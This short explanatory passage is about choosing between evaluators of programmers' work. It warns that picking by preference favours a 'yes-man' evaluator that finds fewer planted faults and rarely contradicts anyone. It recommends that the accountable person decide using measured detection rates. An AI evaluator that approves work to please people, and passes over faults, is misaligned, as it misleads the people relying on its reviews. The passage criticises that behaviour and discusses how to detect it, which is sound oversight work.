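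Choosing between candidate evaluators can recreate the yes-man problem even without any training. Suppose one evaluator finds 60% of planted faults and rarely contradicts anyone, while another finds 85% and often does. If the employer asks its programmers which they prefer, many will choose the first because it approves more of their work. The reviewers may choose it too, because it agrees with them. The employer should leave the choice to the person who will answer for double charges, and show her how many planted faults each evaluator found before anyone tells her which is more pleasant to use.
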